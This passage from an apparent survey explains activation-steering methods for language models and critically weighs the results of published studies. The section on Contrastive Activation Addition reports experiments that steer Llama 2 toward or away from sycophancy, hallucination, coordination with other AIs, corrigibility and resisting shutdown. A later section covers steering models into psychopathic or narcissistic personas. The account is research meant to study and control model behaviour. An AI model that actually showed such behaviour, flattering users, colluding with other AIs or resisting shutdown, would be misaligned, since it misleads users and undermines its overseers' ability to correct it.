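The mean difference had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, including those on two further sets of statements that compare numbers. Its advantage was large in the 13B model and much smaller in the 70B model, where it partly reversed. The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a direction's accuracy as a probe is a poor guide to its effect when added to the activations.

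Some of the gap may come from the lengths of the added vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it changed its own probe's score for the average false statement to the score for the average true one. This makes the vector added along the logistic-regression direction shorter than the mean difference whenever the two point in different directions. A fairer comparison would tune the strength separately for each direction.

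Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) had done this for another measure of truthfulness in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Their method works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Each head computes a short vector, which a learned matrix converts into an update to the residual stream. They paired 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with true and false answers to make 5,918 examples. They then trained one probe per head in LLaMA 7B to distinguish true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate on examples held back from training.

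They kept the most accurate heads, 48 in their main setting, and shifted the output x of each one at every new token:

x' = x + ασθ

Here θ is the truthful direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength. Because α, σ and θ are fixed, the shifts in each layer add up to one constant vector in the residual stream. The method is therefore ordinary steering, with the probes used to decide where to steer.

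For the direction θ, Li and colleagues tried the probe's weights, the mean difference and a random direction, each at its own best strength. They scored answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative, because a model could avoid every untruth by always answering "I have no comment". The score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 42.3% with the mean difference. Although the mean difference scored highest, it also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than the probe's weights did.

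Li and colleagues used the mean difference in their other experiments. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The method needs labelled answers and assumes that one direction per head is enough. That assumption is doubtful, because a second probe, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first, still classified answers better than chance.

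### The first principal component of paired differences

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed a recipe that can do without labels. They insert each text into a template that asks about the concept, along the lines of "The amount of honesty is", and record activations as the model is about to answer. The template is meant to make the model represent the concept at that point, even if the text alone would not. They then take differences between the activations of paired texts and compute the first principal component of those differences. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the formula as

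v = PCA(A⁽ⁱ⁾ − A⁽ʲ⁾)

where A⁽ⁱ⁾ and A⁽ʲ⁾ are the activations for the two texts in a pair. The result is called a reading vector. For functions such as lying, Zou and colleagues instead compare prompts that require the model to perform the function with prompts that do not. They applied the recipe to honesty, power-seeking and emotion, among other things, and favoured unlabelled texts because human labels can introduce bias.

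The recipe can find the wrong property. Suppose the concept lies along the first coordinate, the topic lies along the second, and the differences are (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The variance is 1 along the concept and 9 along the topic, so the recipe returns the topic. With labels, one could reverse the last two differences so that every pair goes from less of the concept to more. The topic would then cancel in the average, which would be (1, 0).

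The order of subtraction within pairs also matters, because standard principal component analysis subtracts the average before measuring the spread. If every difference runs from less of the concept to more, that average is the mean difference, and subtracting it removes the signal the researcher wants. Mixing the order across pairs avoids this. However, a principal component has no preferred sign, so the researcher still needs a few labelled examples to determine whether adding the vector increases or decreases honesty.

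### Subtracting a shared average

Pairs are hard to construct for a concept without an obvious opposite, such as the fantasy genre. Averaging the activations of many fantasy stories requires no pairs, but the average would consist largely of what all text has in common. In many models, activations share a large offset from zero.

Suppose that the average activations for three emotions are happy (5, 2), sad (5, −3) and calm (5, 1). The dot product of happy and sad is 25 − 6 = 19, and their lengths are √29 and √34, so their cosine similarity is about 0.61. They look like related concepts because of the shared 5. The overall average is (5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 2), (0, −3) and (0, 1). Happy and sad now have a cosine of −1, while happy and calm have a cosine of 1. (Real vectors rarely reach these extremes, since subtracting the average leaves them with thousands of coordinates instead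 of one.)

This step is called mean-centring. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtract the average over a sample of general text like that on which the model was trained:

v = μ_target − μ_training

One experiment used GPT-3.5 to generate 200 stories each for fantasy, science fiction and sport, computed a vector for each genre in GPT-2 XL, and used the logit lens to find the tokens each vector promoted. Without centring, the top five tokens were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sport vector promoted "victorious" and "triumph".

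Centring also improved steering. In GPT-J, Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations from prompts that contained examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to the model's activations on prompts without examples. At layer 15, centring raised accuracy across six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English–French translation, and centring did not help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues' measurements of the shared offset did not predict where centring would help, though they had expected it to help most where the offset was largest.

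The vector's meaning depends on which average is subtracted. A vector for fantasy minus general web text includes features that distinguish GPT-3.5's stories from web text, as well as features specific to fantasy. In the first layer of GPT-2 XL, "Celestial" and "Primordial" were among the top tokens for both fantasy and science fiction. Subtracting the average over the three genres, as in the emotion example, would remove the features they all share.

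But the vector then depends on which other concepts are in the set. If elated (5, 6) replaces sad in the example, the overall average becomes (5, 3) and the happy vector becomes (0, −1). It now points in the direction the sad vector did before, although the activations for happy texts have not changed.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

All of these recipes begin with a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder reverses the order: it learns a large set of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each one might represent. It has two parts:

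zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

h ≈ c + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The encoder vector eᵢ and the threshold set by bᵢ determine zᵢ, which measures how active feature i is. The decoder then rebuilds the activation h as a constant c plus a sum of feature directions aᵢ, each multiplied by its zᵢ. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the z values, so that only a few features are active at once.

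In May 2024, Anthropic published sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then briefly put a steered version online as Golden Gate Claude, which mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects.

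Fixing a feature at a value s, and keeping the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, changes the activation to

h' = h + (s − zᵢ)aᵢ

This also adds a steering vector, but the strength at each token depends on how active the feature already is. A trained autoencoder provides the direction without contrast pairs.

Finding a direction with a sparse autoencoder requires training the autoencoder and then searching for a suitable feature. A researcher who wants a direction for desperation may find several related features, or one that responds only to certain phrases. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. This shows what the feature is associated with in those texts, but not what it will do at ten times its normal maximum. Golden Gate Claude demonstrated the method for one concrete object, but it does not establish that the same method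 would isolate an emotion or a trait.

### Confounds in the extraction data

A confound is a property that differs between the two groups of texts along with the concept. In the cat example, happiness was equally common in both groups. Now suppose that 80% of the cat texts are happy and only 20% of the others are. The mean difference becomes

(1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.48)

so steering with it adds 0.6 units of happiness for every unit of "cat". More data of the same kind would not help, because the imbalance is in the averages themselves.

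Topic is a common confound. If most of the sad stories are about illness and most of the happy ones are about holidays, the vector also encodes the difference between those topics. Text length can be a confound too, because activations depend on a token's position and longer texts include later positions. In multiple-choice data, if the answer that shows the behaviour is always labelled "A", the mean difference also includes the difference between the letters A and B.

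Researchers can prevent much of this by balancing the data. They can assign the answer letters A and B at random, and write a story about each topic for every emotion. Marks and Tegmark controlled for a less obvious confound in their statements about cities. If they had picked the countries for false statements uniformly from a list, a statement ending in "China" would have been more likely to be true than one ending in a country with few large cities. They therefore drew those countries with the same frequencies as in the true statements.

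Even with the countries balanced, truth was still confounded with how probable a statement is as text. In Llama 2 70B, the truth of the statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with their probability. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. Using statements and negations together weakens the link between truth and probability, and in the 13B model it strengthened the effects of both directions, as the table shows. But a similar step for number comparisons, adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to those of the form "x is larger than y", cut the mean difference's false-to-true effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it made the probes more accurate. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

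They also computed a mean difference from text unrelated to true or false claims, contrasting passages that ended in a likely word with passages that ended in an unlikely one. The resulting direction was a poor probe for truth, but in the 13B model its false-to-true effect on the Spanish statements was 0.70, nearly as large as that of the direction from cities. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in those statements. A confounded vector can thus pass a steering test if the test contains the same confound.

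When balancing is impractical, researchers can clean the vector afterwards. One method, which Sofroniew and colleagues use for emotion vectors, starts with activations on emotionally neutral text and finds their main principal components p₁, p₂ and so on. It then removes the part of the concept vector that lies along them:

v' = v − (v · p₁)p₁ − (v · p₂)p₂ − …

This cleaning is used because directions in which neutral text varies a lot probably encode topic, style or position. It requires no labels for the confounds, but it can remove too much. If "happy" is the main component of the neutral text in the cat example, cleaning (1.36, 0.48) gives (0.64, −0.48), which is one unit of "cat" minus 0.6 units of "happy". The vector had 0.6 units too much "happy" and now has 0.6 too little, because the two features overlap. The error would be small if the features were nearly perpendicular. Neutral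 text may also vary along the concept itself, in which case cleaning weakens the signal.

### Newer ways to filter or reproduce a mean difference

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses the other concepts in the dataset to decide what to remove. For each concept, the method measures how far activations scatter in every direction from the average of all the concepts' averages. It then looks for directions with a lot of scatter for the target concept and little for the others, by taking the leading eigenvectors of

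S_target − r × (average S of the other concepts)

where each S is a matrix that records the scatter and r sets how heavily to penalise scatter in the others. Suppose that the target has a scatter of 9 in one direction and 16 in another, and that the others average 1 and 16. With r = 1 the scores are 8 and 0, so the method keeps the first direction, whereas ordinary principal component analysis would prefer the second. The steering vector is the part of the centred concept average that lies in the directions kept.

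To test the filter, the researchers planted a confound in ten concepts by drawing about 90% of the examples from a single topic. The centred mean then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. The filtered vector had a cosine of 0.07 with the topic's direction and scored 0.543. Explicitly removing the topic's direction, which requires topic labels, gave a score of 0.583.

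The gains were also substantial on data without a planted confound. On AxBench, a steering benchmark with a wide range of concepts, the full method beat the plain mean difference by 0.36 to 0.47 points in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Filtering alone improved on the mean difference by 0.28 to 0.36 points. A language model did the scoring, but 23 human raters ranked five of the methods in the same order. The full method needs labelled examples of other concepts, of which 5 to 10 were enough for most of the benefit. It also adds two settings. Tuning them for each concept gave the best results, but one fixed choice still beat all the competing steering methods in 10 of 12 comparisons.

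Input optimisation starts with a mean-difference vector and looks for text that has the same effect. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched for a string of tokens that, when appended to a prompt, produces nearly the same activations as a steering vector for answering in German. The string reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly. This is useful where a user can type a prompt but cannot alter activations. Since the target activations come from a mean difference, they include the effects of any confound in that vector.

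## Activation Addition and Contrastive Activation Addition

Activation Addition computes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages over hundreds of pairs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* tests CAA on behaviours that matter for safety, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### One pair of prompts

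Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, looked for a way to steer a model without training anything or labelling any data. The user writes two short prompts, one with the desired property and one with its opposite, such as "Love" and "Hate", and chooses a layer and a steering strength α. The rest is mechanical:

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
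2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at the chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first, token by token, and multiply the result by α.
4. Run the model on the text to be continued, add the result to the activations of its first tokens at that layer, and let the model carry on.

For the i-th token, the new activation is

h'ᵢ = hᵢ + α(h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

where h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ come from the two steering prompts. The method therefore adds a short series of vectors, one for each token of the padded prompts. Both prompts begin with the same start-of-text marker, where the difference is zero. A one-token prompt such as "weddings", paired with an empty one, changes a single activation, that of the first word in the user's text. Later words pick up the change through attention.

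Subtracting the second prompt's activations removes what the two prompts' activations share, as mean-centring does. Adding the activations for "Love" alone did not stop GPT-2 XL from completing "I hate you because" with insults, but adding "Love" minus "Hate" produced "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

### The wedding vector

The main test of effectiveness used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues computed a vector from "weddings" and an empty prompt, set the strength to 1 and generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said". They counted how many contained at least one of nine words such as "bride" or "married". The share rose from about 2% without steering to more than 90% with the vector added at layer 6. Adding the vector at the first layer also worked, and the effect declined at layers after the sixth.

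A sceptic might suspect that the vector does the same thing as typing "weddings" at the start of the prompt. Turner and colleagues compared the two using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. On text from web pages about weddings, the vector cut perplexity to 0.875 times its normal value and the typed word cut it to 0.890. On unrelated text, the vector left it almost unchanged, at 0.994 times, but the typed word raised it to 1.132 times. (A stray word is a crude prompt, so this says little about how steering compares with a well-written one.)

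Adding an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20 made GPT-2 XL abusive. Replacing that vector with the difference between the two words' embeddings, still added at layer 20, had very little effect, so most of the vector's effect came from what the earlier layers computed.

Side effects were small. The wedding vector made "bride" about five times as likely on average, but it also raised the probabilities of "OG" and "08", which have no obvious link to weddings. On nearly 30,000 factual sentences with a missing word, the vector hardly changed how often the right word was among the model's top predictions.

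The 90% figure needs some caution. The researchers picked the prompt because it gave GPT-2 an opening to bring up weddings, and counting keywords does not measure whether the text makes sense. For their other demonstrations, they tried different prompt pairs until they found ones that worked, showed the most compelling of three completions for each, and left out one of twelve vectors because its completions were unimpressive. One failed pair, meant to make the model shout after every mention of a goose, produced gibberish.

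At strength 10, the anger vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to, so it made up about 90% of the next layer's input at those positions. GPT-2 XL still wrote fluent English, perhaps because the method adds nothing to the activations of later prompt tokens.

Turner and colleagues added random vectors as a control. Random vectors as long as the anger vector at strength 1 changed the text little, and vectors ten times that long changed it noticeably but left it coherent. Yet random vectors changed next-token probabilities more than anger vectors of the same length did. The size of a change in the output is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents a concept, and researchers have to check which tokens became more likely.

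### Toxicity and sentiment in newer models

The 2023 version demonstrated the method on GPT-2. The October 2024 revision, retitled *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, included tests on several other models.

One test used the love–hate vector to make OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, less toxic. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that often lead models to write something offensive. The average toxicity score, from an automated classifier, fell by about a sixth, from 0.134 to 0.112. The text also became less fluent, and its perplexity, measured with a separate language model, rose from 8.9 to 13.8. In Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell by only 5%.

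Another test measured whether steering could reverse the sentiment of film reviews as the model continued them. Success was the share of continuations that a classifier assigned to the target sentiment, and disfluency was again perplexity under a separate model.

| Model and target | Success without steering | Success with steering | Disfluency without steering | Disfluency with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
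| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |

In every case, steering raised the success rate and made the text less fluent. Turner and colleagues' claim of state-of-the-art results does not hold for turning positive reviews negative. On that task, FUDGE, an older method that uses a classifier to adjust next-token probabilities, succeeded 53.2% of the time with about the same disfluency as steered OPT.

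Some of the vectors did not work in every model. The wedding vector behaved similarly in GPT-J. In the first Llama 13B, the vectors for love and praise worked, but the ones for anger, for avoiding talk of harm and for moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome did not. Because each concept had only one pair of prompts, it is hard to know whether the model, the concept or the wording of the prompts caused a failure.

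### Many pairs that differ in one letter

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced the dependence on wording by averaging over many contrast pairs. Both halves of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the other letter. For example, a question on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "A" for yes and "B" for no.

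The vector is the mean difference between the activations at the answer letter:

v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

Here D is the set of questions, p is a question, c₊ and c₋ are the two letters, and a is the activation at the chosen layer. Every question appears on both sides of the subtraction, so its topic and wording cancel.

The activation at a single answer letter plausibly contains information about the behaviour that follows, such as corrigibility. Panickssery and colleagues checked what Llama 2 7B Chat wrote after each letter and found that it typically justified the answer. After a letter that stood for agreeing with the user's religious views, for instance, it gave reasons for agreeing.

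The activations also contain information about the answer letter itself. In plots of their first two principal components, the As and Bs always formed separate groups. The two kinds of behaviour separated only about a third of the way through the network, often suddenly. For refusal in the 7B model, the separation was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

The experiments covered seven behaviours, each with 290 to 1,000 pairs and another 50 questions for testing. Most questions came from a set that people at Anthropic had written to evaluate models, while GPT-4 generated those for hallucination and refusal. The models were the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harm. The researchers rescaled the vectors to the same length for every behaviour, so that a strength of 1 changed the activations by the same amount for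 each. They added the vectors at every token after the user's prompt.

### The vector and the system prompt

Panickssery and colleagues compared the vectors with system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. For each behaviour, they wrote one prompt asking for it and another asking for the opposite. The table gives the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

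| Behaviour | No intervention | Vector added | Prompt for the behaviour | Vector subtracted | Prompt against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now) | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
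| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The "survival instinct" row is misleadingly named, because a higher score appears to mean more acceptance of shutdown. The prompt for the behaviour describes the model as not caring about survival, and adding the vector made the 7B model more willing to be unplugged.

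Adding the vector raised the score more than the prompt did for coordination, corrigibility, hallucination and survival instinct, while the prompt raised it more for myopic reward, sycophancy and refusal. Subtracting the vector lowered the score more than the opposing prompt did for five of the seven behaviours. The opposing prompt lowered it slightly more for the other two, myopic reward and survival instinct.

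Sycophancy is the clear failure, because adding its vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60 instead of raising it. Subtracting the vector also lowered the score, to 0.56. The 7B model showed the same pattern. These results do not fit the claim that CAA consistently steered all seven behaviours on multiple-choice questions.

Combining prompting with steering often worked better than either alone. With a prompt for corrigibility, adding the vector raised the corrigibility score from 0.79 to 0.93. With a prompt against refusal, subtracting the vector lowered the refusal score from 0.74 to 0.41. However, for sycophancy and refusal, adding the vector alongside a prompt that encouraged the behavior slightly reduced it.

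The comparison depends on how good the prompts were. The hallucination prompt told the model that it hallucinated a lot, and lowered the score slightly, from 0.54 to 0.52. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that more effort on the prompts might have produced larger effects. Later benchmarks tested steering against stronger prompts.

### Written answers, fine-tuning and general knowledge

A vector computed from answer letters might do no more than change which letter the model picks. Panickssery and colleagues therefore removed the answer options and had GPT-4 score the written answers from 0 to 10 for the behaviour. They ran the same test on copies of the model that they had fine-tuned on the multiple-choice answers. These are the scores for Llama 2 7B Chat, with a strength of 1 in either direction:

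| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No intervention | Vector added | Fine-tuned towards the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 |
| Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 |
| Hallucination | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 |
| Myopic reward | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Survival instinct | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 |
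| Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 |

For five behaviours, adding the vector increased the behaviour in written answers and subtracting it reduced it. One of the five was sycophancy, the behaviour that failed on multiple choice, so multiple-choice results don't reliably predict a vector's effect on ordinary text. The refusal vector clearly affected the choice of letter but had practically no effect on written answers at this strength. Both adding and subtracting the vector for coordination with other AIs slightly increased that behaviour, though all its scores were close to zero.

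Fine-tuning had a larger effect than the vector on written answers for five of the seven behaviours. Fine-tuning for sycophancy backfired, giving a score of 0.00. Panickssery and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise from multiple choice to free text. However, the fine-tuned model also chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the held-out multiple-choice questions, so it may not have learned the behaviour. They did not optimise the fine-tuning settings.

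Adding a vector to a fine-tuned model pushed the score further in both directions for corrigibility, hallucination and myopic reward. For refusal, however, adding the vector to the model fine-tuned to refuse lowered its score from 5.34 to 4.42. Making each CAA vector took under five minutes on one GPU, compared with about ten minutes on two GPUs for fine-tuning.

To test whether steering damages general knowledge, Panickssery and colleagues used 570 questions from MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and cut each one down to two options. Without steering, Llama 2 13B Chat assigned an average probability of 0.63 to the right answer. With steering, the average ranged from 0.57, after subtracting the hallucination vector, to 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50, so the drop to 0.57 removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing, though the researchers consider the effect of steering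 on these scores insignificant. Most of the other changes were much smaller.

### Choosing the layer

No formula gives the best layer, so researchers try many. Panickssery and colleagues steered each layer in turn with strengths of 1 and −1 and measured the effect on held-out questions. The effect was largest at layer 13 of 32 and its neighbours for all the behaviours in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model.

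An early layer may not yet represent an abstract behaviour, which fits the finding that activations group by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the network. A layer near the end leaves few blocks to act on the change. When the researchers added the vector from layer 13 of the 7B model at other layers, it worked at many of them, and even better at some earlier ones. Its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the information by then, so changing it is too late. Activation vectors also get longer through the network, so adding the same vector changes later ones proportionally less, but this gradual growth does not easily explain a sudden drop.

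The best layer also varies with the concept. In GPT-2 XL, Turner and colleagues found that the love vector worked best at layer 6 and a vector for conspiracy theories at layer 23. They attribute the difference to conspiracy theories being a more abstract concept. Such searches usually test every layer with the same multiplier, so a layer that needs a larger or smaller one can look worse than it is.

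### Choosing the positions

Activation Addition adds its vector at the first few tokens of the prompt, while CAA adds its vector at every token after the prompt. Turner and colleagues found that adding their vectors at later prompt tokens steered the model more strongly, but that adding them at the last token reliably broke the syntax. They suggest this happened because the model could not process the addition through attention before choosing the next word.

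CAA adds its steering vector at every token the model generates, so the effect should not fade as the answer gets longer. Panickssery and colleagues note that changing the activations at every generated token limits how strongly one can steer before the text deteriorates, and they propose targeting fewer tokens.

### Why large strengths spoil the text

Both groups found that steering too strongly makes the text worse. GPT-2 XL repeated broken phrases about weddings when Turner and colleagues set the strength of one wedding vector to 100. Panickssery and colleagues used only small multipliers after evaluations by GPT-4 and human readers showed that larger ones reduced the quality of the text.

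Part of the reason is the normalisation described earlier. Another is that a steering vector always contains something besides the intended concept. Suppose a vector has 1 unit of the intended concept and 0.2 units of an unwanted one, such as a tendency to answer "A". The unwanted part may be too small to notice at strength 1, but at strength 10 it is 2 units, twice as large as the intended part was at strength 1.

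*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that useful and harmful parts get mixed. The researchers steered the 128-number output of an attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 70.5% without steering and 71.6% when they steered the whole output with the method of Li and colleagues. Changing only the 84th number raised it to 74.5%, while changing some others reduced it. They tried one in every four numbers, so the best of these 32 results is probably partly due to luck. But steering four helpful numbers together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones lowered it.

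To fix this, they change at most 100 numbers and scale each one in proportion to its current value, so the push differs between inputs. With this method, Gemma 2 9B averaged 84.0% accuracy across five reasoning tests, compared with 82.1% when they replaced the proportional change with a fixed vector. A constant push, as in CAA, is simple but does not suit every input equally well.

### Why the response to strength is S-shaped

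Below the limit, the effect of strength on how often a behaviour appears has to level off because a probability cannot go above 1, so doubling the strength does not always double the effect. Log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, have no such ceiling. They are 0 at 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about 2.2 at 90%.

Suppose that a linear probe w gives the log-odds that the model shows the behaviour, as w · h + b. After steering, they are

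w · (h + αv) + b = (w · h + b) + α(w · v)

The first part is the value without steering. The second is proportional to α, with the same slope for every input, because neither w nor v depends on h.

If a behaviour starts at a probability of 10% and each unit of strength adds 1.1 to the log-odds, the probabilities at strengths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are about 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The equal steps in log-odds raise the probability by 15, 25, 25 and 15 percentage points. Two more units raise it to only about 99%, so the graph of probability against strength is S-shaped.

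The effect also depends on the starting point. With the same vector, a behaviour that starts at 1% reaches only about 3% at strength 1, 8% at strength 2 and 45% at strength 4. An experimenter who stopped at strength 1 might conclude that the vector does nothing.

The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues also produces an S-shaped curve, without assuming such a probe. In their experiments, the probabilities of other concepts could change too, whereas an earlier theorem predicts that they stay constant.

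CAA's figures don't follow the rule exactly. For corrigibility, raising the strength from −1 to 0 adds about 0.5 to the log-odds of the average probability, and raising it from 0 to 1 adds about 1.3. But these probabilities are averaged over 50 questions, and the average of S-curves with different starting points is not generally an S-curve of the same form. Three strengths are too few to determine whether the rule holds.

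### Testing the curve with examples in the prompt

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the rule with many more strengths. They also varied the number of examples in the prompt. Giving a model enough examples of a behaviour can make it continue in the same way, even if its training discourages that behaviour. Their formula combines the two influences:

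log-odds = b + aα + γN^(1−δ)

Here b is the starting point, α is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and δ are constants estimated from data. The exponent is below 1 because each additional example adds less than the one before.

The researchers interpret this in Bayesian terms, as a change in the model's "belief" that it should act out a certain persona. Steering changes the prior (the belief before any examples), and the examples supply evidence. In log-odds, evidence adds to the prior, which is why the two effects add up.

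The researchers used five personas that models normally avoid, including psychopathy and narcissism. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement, and "yes" matched the persona for half of them. The main experiments steered Llama 3.1 8B with CAA vectors at layer 12, using 29 strengths from −3 to 3 and 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 examples. For each of the 725 combinations, they averaged results over 100 randomly chosen prompts.

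To test the formula, they repeatedly left out about three neighbouring strengths, estimated the four constants from the rest and predicted the missing results. The average correlation between predictions and results was 0.98. It was also 0.98 in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a test on Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B. The correlation was lower (0.87) for traits that the model already tended to show.

The formula also predicts how many examples it takes for the persona to become more likely than not, by setting the log-odds to zero:

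N* = [−(aα + b)/γ]^(1/(1−δ))

With b = −2.2, a = 1.1, γ = 0.55 and δ = 0.5, for example, the model needs (2.2/0.55)² = 16 examples without steering, 4 at strength 1, and 36 at strength −1. A modest change in strength can therefore determine whether a prompt of a given length makes the model adopt the persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97.

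These correlations are impressive for a formula with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the omitted steering strengths lay between strengths used to fit the formula, so the researchers were mostly interpolating on a smooth surface. Many results were also close to 1, because the model adopts these personas after relatively few examples. The fit supports the claim that the effects of steering and examples add in log-odds. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian interpretation, since any account in which the two effects add in log-odds would give the same formula.

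The curve holds only over a limited range of steering strengths, which in Llama 3.1 8B was about −3 to 3 for three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 50%, even after many examples. Bigelow and colleagues describe this as a return to chance, but a model that always answered "yes" would also score 50%, because "yes" matches the persona on half of the questions. Giving the same answer every time would fit Taimeskhanov and colleagues' finding that very strong steering leads to the same tokens whatever the input.

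The effect of steering also depends on the layer and the model. In the three smaller models, steering at one layer was consistently the most effective, and Bigelow and colleagues report that steering at most layers had no clear effect. In phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, steering had no clear effect on behaviour. The researchers could not tell whether the model represents these personas non-linearly, whether it hardly represents them, or whether a better method for finding the vector was needed.

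The formula also describes averages over 100 prompts. It assumes that a vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every input, but a good fit to the averages does not test that assumption. The average could rise smoothly even if the vector had no effect on some prompts and lowered the log-odds on others.

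## Why steering works for some prompts, behaviours and models and not others

A steering vector can make a behaviour more likely on average while making it less likely on many individual inputs. Suppose each unit of steering strength changes the log-odds of the intended answer by +3 on five questions and by −1 on five others. The average change is +1 per unit, so a graph of average log-odds against strength is a straight, rising line, even though steering makes the intended answer less likely on half of the questions. On one of those questions, steering at strength 1 could lower the probability of the intended answer from 62% to 38%.

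The original tests of CAA reported averages, which would not reveal inputs where steering had the opposite effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of CAA vectors on each input separately. They call an input anti-steerable if the vector moves the model away from the intended behaviour. This problem also arises with emotion vectors.

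### Steerability of individual inputs

Tan and colleagues tested 40 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of the questions came from the model-written evaluations, for which a language model generated 1,000 questions on each of more than 100 traits and opinions, such as interest in science or desire for power. For each behaviour, the researchers used 40% of the questions to compute the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test it.

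For each test question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour. They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line:

logit difference ≈ c + sα

The slope *s* is the steerability. If the logit difference rises steadily from −1 at strength −1 to 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5. With only two possible answers, the logit difference equals the log-odds, so *s* plays the same role as the constant *a* in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, but *s* describes a single question and *a* describes an average over many prompts.

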